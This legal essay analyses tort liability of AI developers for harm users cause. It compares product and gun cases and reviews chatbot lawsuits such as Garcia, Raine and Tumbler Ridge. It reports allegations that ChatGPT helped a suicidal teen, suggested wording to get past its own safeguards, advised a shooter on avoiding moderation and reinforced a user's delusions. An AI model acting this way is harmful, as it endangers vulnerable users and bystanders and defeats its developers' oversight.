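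The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act has an exception to the immunity it gives gun companies, for those that knowingly break a law on gun sales and thereby cause the harm. Mexico's government relied on this exception to sue seven American manufacturers, arguing that they had aided and abetted dealers who sold to traffickers. In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), a unanimous Supreme Court rejected the claim in an opinion by Justice Kagan. The Court had little doubt that illegal sales took place and that the manufacturers knew it. But a company aids a crime only if it takes an active step to further the crime and wants it to succeed. Mexico had not plausibly alleged this, so the Court did not decide whether the manufacturers had proximately caused the harm.

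Kagan used two earlier cases to show when a company is responsible for what others do with its products or services. In *Direct Sales v United States* (1943), a mail-order pharmacy sold a small-town doctor between 5,000 and 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month. An average doctor needed 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, so he was buying at least 300 times the normal amount of morphine. The pharmacy also offered him discounts on his largest orders and ignored warnings from the authorities, so it was guilty. In *Twitter v Taamneh* (2023), social media companies knew that supporters of the terrorist group ISIS used their platforms but gave them no special treatment, so the companies had not aided an ISIS attack.

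AI developers cannot invoke PLCAA, and *Smith & Wesson* does not protect them against ordinary negligence claims. Mexico had to prove deliberate help only because the act barred it from suing for ordinary negligence. Most AI developers would still have a strong defense against a claim of aiding and abetting. A chatbot that drafts a fraudster's emails does more than a platform that hosts them, but its developer offers the same service to everybody and generally does not want the fraud to succeed. A company that tuned a model for fraud and advertised it to criminals would look much more like the pharmacy.

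### A speed filter and a video call

Two California cases about phones and car crashes had opposite outcomes. In the first, three young men died in Wisconsin in 2017 when their car left the road at about 113 miles per hour. Shortly before, one of them had opened Snapchat, a photo-sharing app, and used its Speed Filter, which shows how fast the phone is moving. Their parents alleged that many users believed the app would reward them for recording 100 miles per hour or more, and that the company, Snap, knew or should have known this from news reports, a petition, an earlier lawsuit and at least three other accidents. Snap had warned people not to use the filter while driving.

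Snap relied on section 230, a 1996 federal statute that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post. In *Lemmon v. Snap*, Judge Wardlaw (2021) held that section 230 did not apply because the parents were complaining about the filter and the reward system, which Snap had designed itself and could have made safer without changing anyone's posts. She described a manufacturer's duty as covering foreseeable misuse as well as proper use.

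The decision only allowed the parents to continue their case, and the court expressly declined to decide whether they had adequately alleged causation. Goldman (2021), in *The Ninth Circuit's Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat's Speed Filter*, predicted that they would probably lose and found the ruling's scope unclear. But Georgia's highest court took a similar view of the duty in *Maynard v Snapchat* (2022), where a driver who was allegedly using the filter hit another car and badly injured a man inside it.

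Apple had won the other case, *Modisette v. Apple Inc* (2018), in the California Court of Appeal. On Christmas Eve 2014, a driver using FaceTime, Apple's video-call app, crashed at highway speed into a car that had stopped because of police activity, killing a five-year-old girl. Apple had applied in 2008 for a patent on technology to block such functions while someone was driving. It received the patent months before it released the phone, which did not include the technology. The girl's family could therefore point to a foreseeable danger and a safer design, both of which Apple had written about.

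The plaintiffs still lost. The court accepted that the accident was foreseeable and that the phone's design was a factual cause of it, but found that Apple owed no duty of care. In its view, Apple had only made the driver's conduct possible, much as the seller of a map, a radio or a hot cup of coffee does, and had not induced him to drive recklessly. The judges also worried about the burden of a general duty to lock phones in cars, since California law allows some uses of a phone while driving. The strict liability claim did not require a duty, but it failed for lack of proximate cause.

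The best explanation for the difference is that Snap had allegedly given young people a reason to speed, whereas the driver in the Apple case would have had the same reason to take a video call whichever company made his phone. The courts were also answering different questions, so the Snapchat parents might not have overcome Apple's causation argument.

### Tesla and the driver who dropped his phone

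*Benavides v Tesla* went further, to a jury verdict. Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver is supposed to watch the road. In April 2019, George McGee was using it in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the vehicle.

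McGee admitted he had not been driving safely. Judge Beth Bloom ruled that this did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he testified he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). She also let the jury consider Tesla's warnings, partly because drivers might have trouble finding them in the manual on the car's touchscreen.

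The claimants' expert, Moore, argued that Tesla could easily have limited this kind of misuse. An order by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) sets out his reasons. Tesla intended Autopilot's steering function for highways and other roads with limited access, but McGee was on a road with cross traffic, cyclists and no central divider. The car could already detect the class of road. At least two other manufacturers confined their systems to suitable roads, and Tesla itself switched Autopilot off if the driver unfastened the seatbelt.

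Autopilot also monitored the driver and, after three warnings for inattention, shut down for the rest of the drive. A driver could restore it by pulling over and restarting, which took McGee an average of two and a half minutes. He had already done this once on the day of the crash. The expert thought that a week's suspension would have changed McGee's behaviour, and Tesla later introduced one. The judge was deciding only whether the jury could hear this evidence, and the jury was free to reject it. The expert's survey of Tesla owners consisted largely of undocumented conversations. The claimants did not need to prove that a safer design existed, because the consumer-expectations test applied in Florida.

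In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% responsible for losses it valued at about $129 million. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), Tesla owed $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled and was not on trial. Tesla maintained that he alone caused the crash and called him "reckless in the extreme", as *Tesla Argues It Deserves a New Florida Trial* reported. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026.

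The verdict against Tesla may be overturned or reduced on appeal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, as pending. In July 2026, business groups asked that court to set the verdict aside. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia did too, and that the states suggested reducing the punitive damages to three times the compensation if Tesla stays liable.

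### Words that other people acted on

Free-speech law adds another obstacle to liability when the defendant supplied words. A court's award of damages is an act of government, so the First Amendment to the US Constitution limits it. In *Brandenburg v Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the government may punish someone for urging others to break the law only if the speech is meant to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. Very little published material meets that test. But the Court designed the test for political advocacy, and courts have not applied it to every use of words.

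*Weirum v RKO General* (1975) is the clearest case of liability. A Los Angeles radio station with a large teenage audience sent a disc jockey around in a red car, announced where he was going and offered cash to the first listener to reach him. Two teenagers racing each other to him, at up to 80 miles per hour, forced another driver off the road and killed him. The California Supreme Court upheld a $300,000 verdict against the station despite the teenagers' bad driving, because the contest was likely to cause just such a race on public roads. The court dismissed the station's First Amendment defence in a few sentences.

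*Herceg v Hustler Magazine* (1987) concerned a 14-year-old boy who died attempting a dangerous sexual practice. A copy of an article about the practice lay near his body. The article had repeatedly told readers not to try it. A jury awarded $182,000 to the boy's mother and a friend who had found him, but a federal appeals court reversed the verdict because the magazine had not incited anyone. The claimants had argued only incitement to the jury, so the court did not decide whether another theory could have succeeded.

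In *Winter v G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on wrong information in *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms to eat, and both needed liver transplants. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of what it publishes. It distinguished earlier cases that held makers of aeronautical charts strictly liable for errors, reasoning that the charts are technical tools, more like a compass than a book about how to use one. It added that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be treated like the charts.

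In *Rice v Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a contract killer had bought *Hit Man*, a manual for professional murderers, and followed many of its instructions when he murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse. To get an early ruling on the First Amendment, the publisher, Paladin, conceded that it had intended to help criminals and had helped this one. A federal appeals court held that the Constitution does not protect deliberate help with murder just because the help comes in a book. Paladin settled before trial. Few publishers would make such a concession, so the case is little guide to the liability of a company that merely expects some readers to be criminals.

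### Which of these companies does an AI developer resemble?

The companies in the weakest positions had usually encouraged the dangerous act. RKO offered money for it, Snap allegedly made it into a game, and Paladin admitted that it wanted to help. McGee said he trusted Tesla's system to stop the car, although Tesla had not asked anyone to look away from the road. A chatbot can also create misplaced trust, or encourage a plan that the user would otherwise have dropped. The developer then cannot say, as Apple could, that its product only made the conduct possible. The developer has a much better argument if the user arrived with a settled plan and wanted technical help, and the user's victim sues.

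Most developers know that some users will commit crimes, but that kind of general knowledge did not make Beretta liable. A company is at greater risk of liability when it knows about a particular customer. *Hamilton* left room for a claim about a known rogue distributor, and the seller in *Direct Sales* knew whom it was supplying. Users sometimes tell a chatbot that they intend to hurt someone. The company plainly knows this if a safety employee has read the messages, but if only an automated filter has flagged them, a court would have to decide whether that counts as knowledge. For negligence, it may be enough that a careful company would have had someone read them.

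How specific the help was also matters, which puts a model's developer in a worse position than a book's publisher. *Hit Man* gave every reader the same instructions, whereas a model can adapt its answer to one user's equipment, location and mistakes, and then answer the next question. Publishers also rely on somebody else having written the book. Putnam had bought finished copies of the mushroom guide from a British publisher and had neither written nor edited it. A developer whose model wrongly tells a user that a photographed mushroom is edible has no separate author to blame. The model's answer looks more like a reading from a faulty instrument. But it is still made of words, and a court could reasonably worry that liability for every error would make developers withhold useful information.

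That worry also limits the argument from safer design. Apple had a safer design and won anyway, partly because a general lock would have interfered with lawful uses. Ramakrishnan gives an AI example in which a model teaches a beginner to code so well that he can later break into a cryptocurrency wallet. Refusing to teach coding would have prevented the theft, but hardly anyone thinks the developer should have refused. The victim has a better case if the model could have refused a narrow group of requests with little burden on anyone else, as Tesla could have kept Autopilot off unsuitable roads.

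Being a bystander can help or hurt a victim's claim. Benavides and Angulo had no part in the decision to trust Autopilot, so nobody could argue to a jury that they should have read the manual. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* contrasts their case with an earlier trial that Tesla won, over a crash in which the driver had been drinking. The alcohol may explain that result as well as any other factor does. Bystanders can also be harder to protect legally, because there are so many of them. The New York court was unwilling to make gun makers liable to everyone who might be shot, and a court could likewise refuse to make a chatbot's maker liable to everyone its users might defraud.

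The biggest difference between AI developers and gun makers is control after the sale. Beretta could not see who had its guns, and the federal agency that traced crime guns did not tell manufacturers the results. A developer that hosts its model can cut off a user, and Tesla's weak suspension rule shows how a jury might hear that a company noticed repeated misuse and kept letting the customer back in. But in *Hamilton*, the New York Court of Appeals repeated its rule that a defendant generally has no duty to control other people's conduct, even when it could. A victim in New York would do better to argue that the developer's own system supplied the harmful answer than that the developer failed to police its user.

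A victim suing a developer that published its model's weights would have to challenge the decision to publish them. If the developer knew that anyone could cheaply remove the safeguards, the victim could compare it to the forklift maker in *Lopez*, which chose to sell a machine with a removable guard.

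## How have courts treated chatbots whose users then harmed themselves or others?

By early December 2026, victims and bereaved families had filed dozens of American lawsuits over deaths and injuries that followed conversations with chatbots. In these cases, no court appears to have decided whether the user's own act frees the company from liability. Judges have ruled mainly on preliminary matters, such as whether a claim may continue and whether the public may read the conversations. When a defendant moves to dismiss a case before anyone has heard evidence, the judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true. A claimant who survives that motion has shown that the claim is legally possible but hasn't proved anything about the chatbot.

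### When a suicide breaks the chain of causation

American courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause as a matter of law, so a judge could end the case without letting a jury consider whether the defendant should have foreseen the death. Bernabe (2025), in *Nevada Supreme Court abandons "suicide rule" and adopts proximate cause analysis*, traces this "suicide rule" to the idea that suicide is so contrary to human nature that nobody could expect it. He replies that suicide is a common cause of death, particularly among young Americans, and that a defendant can often foresee it.

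Courts made several exceptions. A defendant could be liable if the wrong left the victim delirious or with an uncontrollable impulse to die. The House of Lords reasoned similarly in *Corr*. A jail or hospital could be liable because it had custody of the person, like the police in *Reeves*. Some states allowed liability for psychiatrists, or for doctors generally. Courts were also harsher on defendants who had caused the victim's distress on purpose.

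Long (2019), in *Abolishing the Suicide Rule*, found that courts were still usually reluctant to impose liability for negligence that led to a suicide, but saw a slight trend towards the ordinary rules of causation. South Carolina's highest court then applied those rules in a product liability case. A defective airbag had worsened a driver's injuries in a crash, and his widow argued that the resulting pain gave him an uncontrollable impulse to kill himself. According to Justia's *Wickersham v. Ford Motor Company*, a jury found for her on every claim, and Ford appealed. The South Carolina court ruled that suicide does not always break the chain of causation. Under its test, quoted in HPYLaw's *Can Text Messages Or An Airbag Cause A Suicide?*, the judge first decides whether the suicide was unforeseeable as a matter of law. If it was not, the jury considers whether it was foreseeable.

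Nevada followed in *Bourne v. Valdes* (2025), a malpractice case. The trial judge had ruled for a doctor, reasoning that the patient's suicide prevented liability (FindLaw, *Bourne v. Valdes*). The state's supreme court rejected that rule and held that a doctor may be liable if careless treatment made the suicide foreseeable, but that an unforeseeable suicide is still a superseding cause.

Claimants can lose under the foreseeability test too. Day on Torts' *Suicide and Foreseeability* describes *Cotten v. Wilson* (2019), in which a psychiatrist had just ended a personal relationship with a woman he knew had once attempted suicide. He let her stay alone in his home, where there was an unsecured gun, and she killed herself. The Tennessee Supreme Court held that her suicide was a superseding cause. A chatbot company might therefore escape liability even if it knew in general terms that a user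 was vulnerable. But it usually has much better evidence of the user's state of mind than most defendants, because it stores the user's messages, sometimes including ones sent minutes before the death.

Many of the suits against OpenAI are in California, where older decisions help the company. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), an appeals court said a merely negligent defendant is not liable if the victim could still control the decision to die. A defendant who intended to cause serious mental distress might still be liable. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. OpenAI can compare itself to the pastors when a family complains that it failed to get help for a user. The comparison is weaker when the family complains that ChatGPT's answers made the suicide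 more likely.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for talking with fictional characters. He became attached to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, and in February 2024 he killed himself moments after his last exchange with it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. She alleged that the app imitated people too convincingly and did not check users' ages, and that the defendants knew it was dangerous. The defendants relied mainly on the First Amendment and the argument that the app was a service. They also argued that they owed Sewell no duty because they had no special relationship with him.

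In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims continue. Florida courts usually recognise a duty to prevent someone's suicide only if the defendant has taken custody of that person. The plaintiff, Garcia, admitted that the company never had custody of her son, and Conway found no authority for treating control over an app as equivalent to custody. But Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable, general risk to others that they can control. Conway held that Garcia's allegations about the app's release were enough to support this second duty.

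The judge did not rule on whether Sewell's suicide was a superseding cause. She came closest in two passages on narrower points. When deciding whether the app was a product, she wrote that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. That statement concerns factual cause, so a court could accept it and still find that the suicide was a superseding cause. She also considered what a warning from the company would have changed. In Florida, a failure-to-warn claim fails if the person owed the warning would not have read it or already knew of the danger. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the risks, which was enough at that stage.

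In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman asked whether Garcia would have seen a warning, since she did not use the app. This objection would have been serious at trial, although app stores rated Character.AI as suitable for children 12 and over, and a parent might well have looked at a stricter rating. Goldman also thought the judge's distinction between defects in the app and ideas expressed in it was illusory, and he expected the defendants to do better once they could introduce evidence.

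JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case. The parties had 90 days to complete the settlement or show good cause to reopen the case. The companies also agreed to settle similar suits by parents in Colorado, New York and Texas. Conway's order therefore remains a trial judge's ruling on allegations. Other judges may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it.

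### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the ban in the terms of use

Adam Raine was 16 when he killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August. They alleged that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times in his conversations with ChatGPT, and that the chatbot mentioned it 1,275 times. They also alleged that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that nobody ended the conversations or alerted his family.

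The flagged messages are good evidence that OpenAI could have detected the danger. ChatGPT's 1,275 mentions of suicide are weaker evidence that it encouraged suicide, because a chatbot also mentions suicide when it urges someone to call a crisis line. The parents' more serious allegations are that, in some of its answers, ChatGPT gave Adam practical help and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

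In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that it had caused Adam's death. It blamed his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, and pointed to signs that he had been suicidal long before he used it. According to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* (Silberling, 2025), the company also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times over about nine months. OpenAI argued that Adam had broken its rules, which require users under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibit all users from seeking help with self-harm and from getting round the safeguards. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that the company was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT the way it was designed to work.

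OpenAI's ban on self-harm requests is poor evidence that Adam's use was unforeseeable. A company bans such requests because it expects some users to make them, and OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT to respond to them. In October 2025, it disclosed that about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users (0.15%) discuss suicide with ChatGPT, according to JURIST. Similarly, the tyre maker in *Uniroyal* was held liable even though its label warned of the exact accident that occurred.

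OpenAI could argue more narrowly that it foresaw requests about self-harm but not the particular way Adam got past the safeguards. This would help if he had found a trick that no reasonable engineer would have anticipated. But his parents allege that ChatGPT itself suggested how he could phrase his requests so that it would answer them. If a jury believed that, it would have little reason to call the method unforeseeable.

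The terms may still help the company on other issues. They are some evidence that it took care, although a safeguard built into the model protects a distressed user far better than a clause he has probably never read. They could also support reducing damages for the user's own fault, but a jury would have to be willing to hold a suicidal 16-year-old to a rule against seeking help with suicide. Any limit on liability in the terms may not bind a minor, because minors can generally cancel their contracts. Garcia, acting on her son's behalf, cancelled any contract he might have made with Character Technologies.

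The 100 referrals also help both sides. They show that OpenAI had built a safeguard that often worked. But each one shows that the system recognised a possible danger, so a claimant can ask why it went on answering and why 100 signs of danger led to nothing stronger than another referral. A jury would need the transcripts to know what was said between the referrals. OpenAI filed them under seal, and said in a December 2025 update that the family had chosen to keep only part of them secret.

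In October 2025, the Raines amended their complaint to accuse OpenAI of deliberately weakening its self-harm safeguards before Adam died. They may have done this to avoid California's stricter causation rule for negligence. The accusation would not fit *Tate* perfectly, since deciding to weaken a safeguard is different from intending to distress a user. No court appears to have ruled on causation in *Raine*, and families have kept filing similar cases. In October 2026, the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law announced three more suits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

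### Users who followed the advice

OpenAI's misuse defence is much weaker when a user asks an ordinary question and follows the chatbot's advice. In October 2026, the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy sued the company in California. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their allegations that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive, and that this amounted to practising medicine without a licence. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor had sued in July, alleging that bad medical advice from ChatGPT, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (a blocked artery in the lung).

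If those allegations are true, the users resemble the innocent user who took the toxic dose, whose act would not free the developer from liability under any of the three tests. OpenAI can point to its warnings that users should check important answers, but a user's failure to do so would ordinarily only reduce the damages.

The pastor must also show that he would have seen a doctor sooner without ChatGPT's answers and that earlier treatment would have prevented or lessened the injury. The parents must show that their daughter would not have reduced her medicine anyway. OpenAI may also cite the mushroom-book case, *Winter*, in which the court held that the publisher had no duty to check the facts. The parents have a fairly good reply, since a dosing schedule written for one patient is closer to professional advice than to a book sold to the public. Neither suit appears to have produced a ruling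 on causation.

### Three attacks on other people

When a user attacks someone else, the company can blame the harm on the user's criminal act as well as the user's free choice, and can argue that it had no relationship with the victim. Three sets of lawsuits test these arguments on different facts.

In April 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. The widow of one victim alleges that ChatGPT helped him plan the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the claim, arguing that it could not have known of his plan and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped the attack. In October 2026, the widow answered OpenAI's separate free speech defence by arguing that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech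 Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion.

The second attack took place on 10 February 2026 in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed two relatives at home and six people at a school, then herself. Another 27 people were injured, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025 after she described scenarios of gun violence. Its staff had discussed telling the police but decided against it, and she later opened a second account. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that Altman has since apologised publicly for the failure to alert the police.

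Families began suing OpenAI in California in April 2026, stressing that the company had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* later reported 37 claims. British Columbia sued in September, alleging that OpenAI's leaders had overruled employees who recommended notifying the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

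OpenAI first argued that the Tumbler Ridge cases belonged in Canada, citing the location of the witnesses and British Columbia's interest in its own schools, police and gun laws (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It also filed a motion to dismiss the claims on their merits, and a largely unredacted version became public on 7 December. In the only recent ruling, on 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep all of the quoted conversations sealed, allowing redactions only for weapons guidance and references to third parties. No court has ruled on causation in these cases.

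In the third attack, in August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself. Her heirs sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had fed his paranoid delusions (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*). The case is called *First County Bank v. OpenAI* after the bank that represents her estate. Soelberg's estate filed a separate federal suit. In March 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss that suit because it largely duplicated the mother's case in state court (Kang, 2026, *OpenAI Wants 'Parallel' ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Suit Tossed*). Neither case appears to have produced a ruling on causation.

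### What the company knew

OpenAI's claim of ignorance is plausible in some of these cases and weak in others. If the Florida gunman never revealed his plan, the company can say his conversations looked like millions of innocent ones. His victim's widow would then have to argue either that the messages taken together should have caused alarm, or that ChatGPT should have refused the requests whatever his purpose.

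OpenAI can hardly say the same about Tumbler Ridge. It had identified Van Rootselaar's account, judged her messages serious enough for a ban and considered calling the police. Its position is closer to that of a gun maker that knows of a particular rogue distributor, a situation *Hamilton* left open. OpenAI can still argue that it did not know she would attack anyone, since people who write about violence seldom commit it. That defence is more limited, and a jury could fairly ask what danger the staff had in mind when they discussed reporting her.

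According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says in its defence that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. It accuses the claimants of quoting selectively. As in Adam Raine's case, the numbers show that the safeguards often worked, but also that the system repeatedly detected trouble. They don't show what ChatGPT provided when it did not refuse. The magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised her on how to avoid OpenAI's moderation.

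### Did OpenAI have to warn anyone?

In American law, people generally have no duty to protect a stranger from someone else. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student, Prosenjit Poddar, told a psychologist at a university hospital that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police briefly detained Poddar at the psychologist's request, then released him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later Poddar killed her.

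The California Supreme Court held that a therapist's special relationship with a patient can create a duty to people the patient threatens. A therapist who realises, or by professional standards should realise, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the facts, that may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. The court thought the danger to life outweighed the patient's interest in confidentiality.

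Four years later, in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court limited the idea. A county had released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood. He killed a five-year-old boy within a day. The court held that the county had no duty to warn the neighbourhood, because he had not threatened an identifiable victim. California's legislature later wrote a similar limit into its statute on psychotherapists.

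OpenAI relies on both parts of this law in the Tumbler Ridge cases. According to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company denies in its motion that a chatbot developer has a therapist's special duty to warn, and adds that even therapists have that duty only when a patient clearly threatens a specific person. The argument is strong under *Tarasoff* and *Thompson* because OpenAI does not diagnose its users, and nothing in the public accounts shows that Van Rootselaar named her victims to ChatGPT.

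In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI over a stalker, alleging facts much closer to those of *Tarasoff*. She alleges that the company knew the man was dangerous and failed to warn the people named in his conversations. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, she also says the company had once deactivated his account after flagging it for activity concerning "Mass Casualty Weapons". A court could extend *Tarasoff* to her case without requiring the company to report every threat against the public at large.

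The best argument for a broader duty is that OpenAI may learn more about a dangerous person than a therapist does, and can easily ban the account or call the police. The best objection is the number of false alarms. If one in a million of 800 million users were planning an attack, there would be 800 such people. An automated filter that caught 99% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everybody else would flag 792 attackers and about 800,000 harmless people, so roughly 999 of every 1,000 reports would be about someone harmless. Many of those people would be novelists, frightened people or teenagers making bad jokes, and some would stop confiding in a chatbot if they knew that the police might read their words.

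This is a good reason not to require a report whenever a filter flags a message, but a much weaker reason to require nothing after trained employees have read the conversations and discussed calling the police. The company might also cite privacy law, but Corley found that it had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy statute, applies to ChatGPT. Where the Act applies, it lets a company tell the authorities about an emergency that threatens someone's life.

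If Canadian law governs, the requirement of a specific victim may be looser. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), Canada's Supreme Court allowed a psychiatrist to break confidentiality about a man who had planned to kill prostitutes in one part of Vancouver. The court referred to danger to an identifiable person or group, which could include the pupils of a school. But the danger also had to be imminent, and OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's account about eight months before the shooting. The case also concerned permission to disclose, not a duty to disclose.

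Some of the claimants' arguments do not depend on *Tarasoff*. A special relationship matters when the defendant is accused of failing to control or report somebody else, but it matters less when the defendant's own conduct created the danger. The stalking victim also alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o, the model the man used, to favour engagement over safety, and removed safeguards that would have made it reject false beliefs. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes her claim that this created a foreseeable risk of harm to "identifiable individuals". Garcia won on duty in this way. She could not show a special relationship, but the judge accepted that releasing a dangerous app might create a duty. The Florida State widow can cite the same Florida rule, but her judge may decide that a shooting is a less foreseeable result of releasing a chatbot than a user's suicide.

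### The attacker's own crime

OpenAI's broadest position is that it should not be legally responsible for what its users do. Under the older free-choice test, that would be a good defense in the two shooting cases if the killers had planned their attacks and understood what they were doing. But most American courts would find it difficult to treat a shooting as a superseding cause if OpenAI's carelessness was letting someone who appeared to be planning one keep getting help from its chatbot.

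The free-choice test is less helpful to OpenAI in *First County Bank*. If Soelberg killed his mother because he believed she was part of a plot against him, he acted deliberately but did not understand the true facts. If ChatGPT strengthened that belief, OpenAI would be relying on a choice that its own product had distorted. His mother's estate therefore has a better causation argument than the shooting victims do, if it can prove how the conversations affected his mind. He may already have been ill, and his extensive use of ChatGPT does not prove that he would otherwise have left her alone. Soelberg's own estate has the additional problem that courts often refuse to compensate people for the consequences of their own serious crimes.

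Factual causation may be the greater obstacle in the Tumbler Ridge cases. The claimants allege that an update in autumn 2025 made violent material easier to obtain. OpenAI replies that Van Rootselaar complained about the newer model after a series of cautious answers and said she would use a different AI tool. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. If that is right, a jury might conclude that she would have carried out the attack even without ChatGPT's answers.

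To succeed on the claim about the police, the families must also show that a report in June 2025 would probably have prevented a shooting the following February. The police might have visited the shooter's home, taken away any guns or arranged treatment, but they might also have found no grounds to act. The second account could help the families, because OpenAI had another chance to act closer to the attack if it knew, or should have known, that the same person had returned.

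### Did ChatGPT's developer aid and abet the attack?

The Tumbler Ridge families also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the killer, which is more serious than negligence. The main obstacle to this claim is the Supreme Court's decision in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). In 2017, a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul. Relatives of one victim sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a federal anti-terrorism statute. They argued that the companies knew ISIS supporters used their platforms, did too little to remove them and recommended their posts to others.

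The Court started from *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), in which a burglar killed a man during a break-in. The burglar's partner had kept the accounts for his criminal business and helped to sell the stolen goods. A federal appeals court held her liable for the killing because she knew about the wider criminal enterprise and had given it substantial help over several years. Courts applying that case consider what kind of act the defendant encouraged, how much help it gave and for how long, whether it was present, its relationship to the wrongdoer, and its state of mind.

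On that approach, the social media companies were not liable, because they had done little more than fail to stop a known kind of abuse. Even their recommendation systems matched ISIS posts to interested people just as they did any other content. The Court required conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and it would not assume that a communications company must remove customers whenever it learns they are using its service for illegal purposes.

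*Garcia* shows a way around *Taamneh*, but it may not help the shooting victims. Conway let Garcia pursue a claim that Google had aided Character Technologies. She accepted allegations that Google's own researchers had identified the dangers of the underlying technology and that Google had supplied computing services tailored to Character Technologies. But Google allegedly aided a business partner it knew well, whereas OpenAI offered Van Rootselaar the same service as its other users. ChatGPT does write a new answer for each person, but it does so automatically, and OpenAI can compare that to the recommendation systems in *Taamneh*.

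The *Garcia* order helps the families more on the question of knowledge. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge, and ignoring warning signs is not enough. Conway cited an earlier case in which a court inferred that a bank knew of a fraud partly because the bank's own investigator had examined the accounts and quickly found unusual activity. OpenAI's internal discussion of Van Rootselaar's account looks similar, although what the staff concluded about her intentions is still disputed.

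Even if the families prove that the company knew, they must also show that it knowingly took part in what she was doing. OpenAI banned her first account and reports 1,800 refusals, which would make it difficult to argue that the company wanted her to succeed. The report that ChatGPT advised her on avoiding moderation is damaging, but it suggests a badly designed system more than a company that joined in a crime. It would be more useful to the families in their negligence claim, which does not require proof that anyone at OpenAI wanted to help her.

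## Is the user or the company responsible for content that the user asked for?

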